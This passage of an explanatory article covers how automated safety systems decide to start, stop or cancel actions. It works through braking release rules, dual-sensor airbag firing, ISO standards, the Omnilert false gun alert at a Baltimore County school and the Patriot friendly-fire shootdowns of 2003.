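A system also needs a rule for ending an action, and that rule should not simply be the reverse of the rule for starting one. Full braking from 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds, or 52 frames. The example detector misses a real pedestrian in 20% of frames, so if one miss released the brakes, the car would have about a one in 110,000 chance of braking to a standstill without interruption.

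Waiting for five misses in a row lowers the chance of a wrong release to 1.2%, but only if the misses are independent. If each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance of a wrong release is about 60%. That falls to 7% if the system waits for 15 misses and to 0.15% if it waits for 30. Braking may cause misses, because it tilts the car forward and changes the camera's view.

Holding the brakes longer makes false activations worse. An extra half second of unnecessary full braking slows the vehicle by another 14 km/h. In the earlier field study, false activations in one maker's trucks lasted 0.29 seconds and slowed the truck by about 1 mph. An extra half second of braking each time would have increased that to 2.6 mph.

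A compromise is to release the brakes in stages as well. After a few misses, the car could ease from full to light braking, then brake hard again at the next detection. It would release the brakes completely only after a longer run of misses, or when another sensor shows the road is clear.

### A second channel when there is no time

Airbags can't wait for many observations. *On using Machine Learning Algorithms for Motorcycle Collision Detection* (2024) gives 12 milliseconds as a sufficiently short prediction time for a motorcycle airbag, about a third of the time between camera frames at 30 frames a second. According to the paper, designers should also avoid false deployment "at all costs", because some of these airbags stay inflated for seconds, blocking the rider's view and making steering harder.

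Car makers have long required two sensors to agree before an airbag fires. In one design, described in an Auto Repairs HQ service manual, primary sensors measure how severe the crash is and a safing sensor, also called an arming sensor, confirms it. Current reaches the igniter only when a primary sensor and the safing sensor are closed at the same time. Another Auto Repairs HQ manual, *Safing Sensor*, describes the safing sensor as an electromechanical switch in the firing circuit that closes above a set deceleration. Software can't close such a switch by mistake. *Electronic Crash Sensors for Restraint Systems* (1990) introduced a design that replaced the mechanical switch with a dual electronic accelerometer.

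The benefit can be very large. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in 1,000 hours and the signal lasts 10 milliseconds. If the sensors are independent, their false signals overlap at a rate of:

2 × (1/1,000)² × (0.01/3,600) = 5.6 × 10⁻¹² per hour

That is once in 180 billion hours. But requiring both sensors to detect a crash also means missing more crashes. If each sensor misses 1% of them, requiring both raises the miss rate to almost 2%.

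Independence matters far more than the quality of either sensor. If just one false signal in 1,000 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as a pothole, they fail together once in a million hours, 180,000 times more often than if they were independent. A second accelerometer would register the same jolt, so it would protect poorly against the fault in the Honda vans. A pressure sensor inside the door would be more useful because it responds when something crushes the door.

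*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies the same principle to sensors that use machine learning. It recommends checking whether the sensor and the guard that monitors it depend on similar input data, since one bad input could then defeat both. It also suggests keeping machine learning out of the guard. For example, a photocell is a simpler way to detect that a drone is flying in poor light than an estimate of the network's confidence.

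### How one airbag design can still fail

*QuantUM* (Leitner-Fischer and Leue, 2011) uses a computer analysis of an airbag controller from the supplier TRW to show how two sensor channels can depend on one weak point, the microcontroller. Every 20 milliseconds, the microcontroller checks a main sensor and a safety sensor. If both exceed a threshold in three consecutive checks, it registers a crash, arms the firing chip, switches on a transistor that powers the igniter, and sends the command to fire.

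This design combines a confirmation rule, a second sensor and a firing sequence with separate steps. The three checks span at least 40 milliseconds, so the same rule would be too slow for the motorcycle airbag.

Leitner-Fischer and Leue used a program to search a model of an airbag system for every chain of events that could fire the airbag without a crash. It found 738 such chains, which they reduced to five combinations of causes. A short circuit in the firing chip was the only fault that could fire the airbag alone. A failed microcontroller could also fire the airbag if it then sent the arming, power and firing commands, whatever the two sensors measured. The sensors are separate, but the microcontroller evaluates both and controls every later step. Many newer controllers have a second processor for this reason.

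The study's probabilities are rough because TRW's real figures were confidential, but the weak points depend on how the parts are connected, not on those probabilities.

Protection against false deployment must not delay the airbag. CarPro's *Weekly Recalls* (2026) reports that Chrysler recalled 419,035 Jeep Grand Cherokees in 2026 because a software error could delay the side airbags in a crash. The Chrysler and Honda recalls came within weeks of each other, covered almost equal numbers of vehicles, and concerned opposite errors in airbag deployment.

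### The point of commitment

A staged action should have a defined point of commitment, after which the system can no longer cancel it without harm. The system can keep gathering evidence until that point without delaying the action. For example, an implanted defibrillator can check the heart's rhythm again while it charges.

A car can similarly cancel a brake command during the 0.30 seconds before the brakes respond, when nine more frames arrive. Suppose the system cancels the command unless at least five of those frames contain a detection. If the frames are independent, the system would fail to cancel one false command in 30,000 and would wrongly cancel 2% of real ones. With 80% persistence, it would fail to cancel about a third of false commands and would wrongly cancel about 10% of real ones.

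The second result is much worse because the new frames mostly repeat the old errors. Wrongly cancelling an action can also kill, as it did when a patient's defibrillator stopped charging during fibrillation. The system should therefore require strong evidence to cancel, and return to a milder stage instead of starting over.

### What the ISO standards ask

ISO 26262 is one of two international standards that cover these decisions in cars. It deals with faults in electronics and software, such as a short circuit. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. For hardware at level D, the target is fewer than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours. Bosch sells an airbag crash sensor developed for systems with requirements up to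 level D.

ISO 26262 limits reaction time using the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a dangerous event if nothing intervened. The system must detect the fault and reach a safe state before that interval ends. Suppose a fault makes a car brake at 8 m/s², with another car half a second behind. By the calculation used for the rear-end table, the crash becomes unavoidable after 0.58 seconds of braking. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to release, the system has 0.38 seconds to detect the fault. An airbag inflates far too fast for this kind of correction, so the design has to prevent the faulty deployment.

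ISO 21448 covers errors that occur when nothing is broken, such as a detector mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. Makers following it look for conditions that trigger such errors, decide how much risk is acceptable, and show that the remaining risk, from both late and false braking, is below that level. The standard sets no universal limit on false activations per hour and no reaction time in milliseconds, so makers must derive and defend their own. They can also reduce the risk by restricting the function, for example by capping its braking force.

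Neither standard specifies how many misses a maker should accept to avoid a false activation. That number depends partly on whether the car has a driver as backup.

### Human confirmation: a false gun alert in Baltimore County

If an action can wait for seconds or minutes, a person can check the evidence first. Several people did so at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, but armed police still came for a student who had been eating crisps.

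The school system uses Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for guns. The software flagged a 16-year-old waiting outside after football practice. The company told The Banner, a local news outlet, that his Doritos bag looked like a gun because of the lighting, the bag's colours and the way he held it. But The Banner later reported that Maryland's inspector general for education had found that the software reacted to the position and angle of his hand, not to the bag alone. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that a lawsuit alleges the software's confidence was 90%.

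Omnilert's reviewers agreed that the image showed a gun and forwarded it to the school system. Their review added little independent evidence because they were looking at the same misleading image the software had analyzed. A company spokesperson said that it still looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it wasn't one, though the student, who saw it later, disagreed.

The school system's safety staff then got it right. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline.

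| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police facilitator review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Officers pointed guns at the student, then handcuffed and searched him. The lawsuit says that they also detained three of his teammates.

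Under the school system's rules, police should respond only after safety staff validate an alert. But the software had sent the alert to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, "for awareness purposes". The principal opened the video on a phone and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that a person doing this could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

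Three people cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the cancellation did not stop every route from the alert to the police. If the alert had gone to other staff only after someone had validated it, the route through the principal would have been closed. The precinct could also have asked whether safety staff had validated the alert before it sent armed officers. One of the three people who cancelled it worked with the police department, so someone there could have answered that question 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

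The Charles County school district, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that the district had had no false positives and that "principals are not security experts". The district is smaller, so its record doesn't prove that its procedure is better, but sending alerts to fewer people does mean fewer people to notify when one is cancelled.

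The number of alerts is also a problem for reviewers. Baltimore County's staff had received thousands since 2023, of which fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If the system's 9,500 cameras raised 5,000 alerts in 18 months, each camera raised one about every 25,000 hours on average, but staff received about nine a day. Reviewers who see that many harmless alerts may start to dismiss alerts too quickly and miss a real one.

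Four students sued Omnilert, the county and its school board on 17 November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, they want a court to ban such systems from the county's schools until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

### Patriot: when operators trust the software

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system had wrongly classified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles.

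Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of engagements hit friendly forces, which matches two friendly aircraft among eleven targets.

The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in 30 days. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. If the software had misclassified one flight in 1,000, it would have produced 41 false targets alongside the nine real ones. Reaching 99% certainty that a target was hostile, from starting odds of one to 4,000, would have required evidence with a likelihood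 ratio of about 400,000.

The system for identifying friendly aircraft could not provide evidence that strong. It sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer, silence multiplies the odds that the aircraft is an enemy by at most ten, from one in 4,000 to one in 400. Repeating the query adds almost no evidence if the aircraft's transponder is broken. The Defense Science Board found that the system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

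To correct the software, operators needed information it lacked, such as the planned routes of friendly aircraft or data from other radars, but they often had little of either. The review found that communication links between air defence systems were inadequate and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". An operator who sees only the software's classification has no independent basis for approving or rejecting it.

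An Army briefing after the war advised crews to run Patriot manually and avoid "autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. In an account published by CNAS (2017), a US defence think tank, a psychologist who had been familiar with Patriot since the late 1970s found that the human side of automation was often the hardest part to fix.

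More human control also has a drawback, because operators may not be able to check every target in a heavy attack. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, when operators would have the least time to tell them apart.
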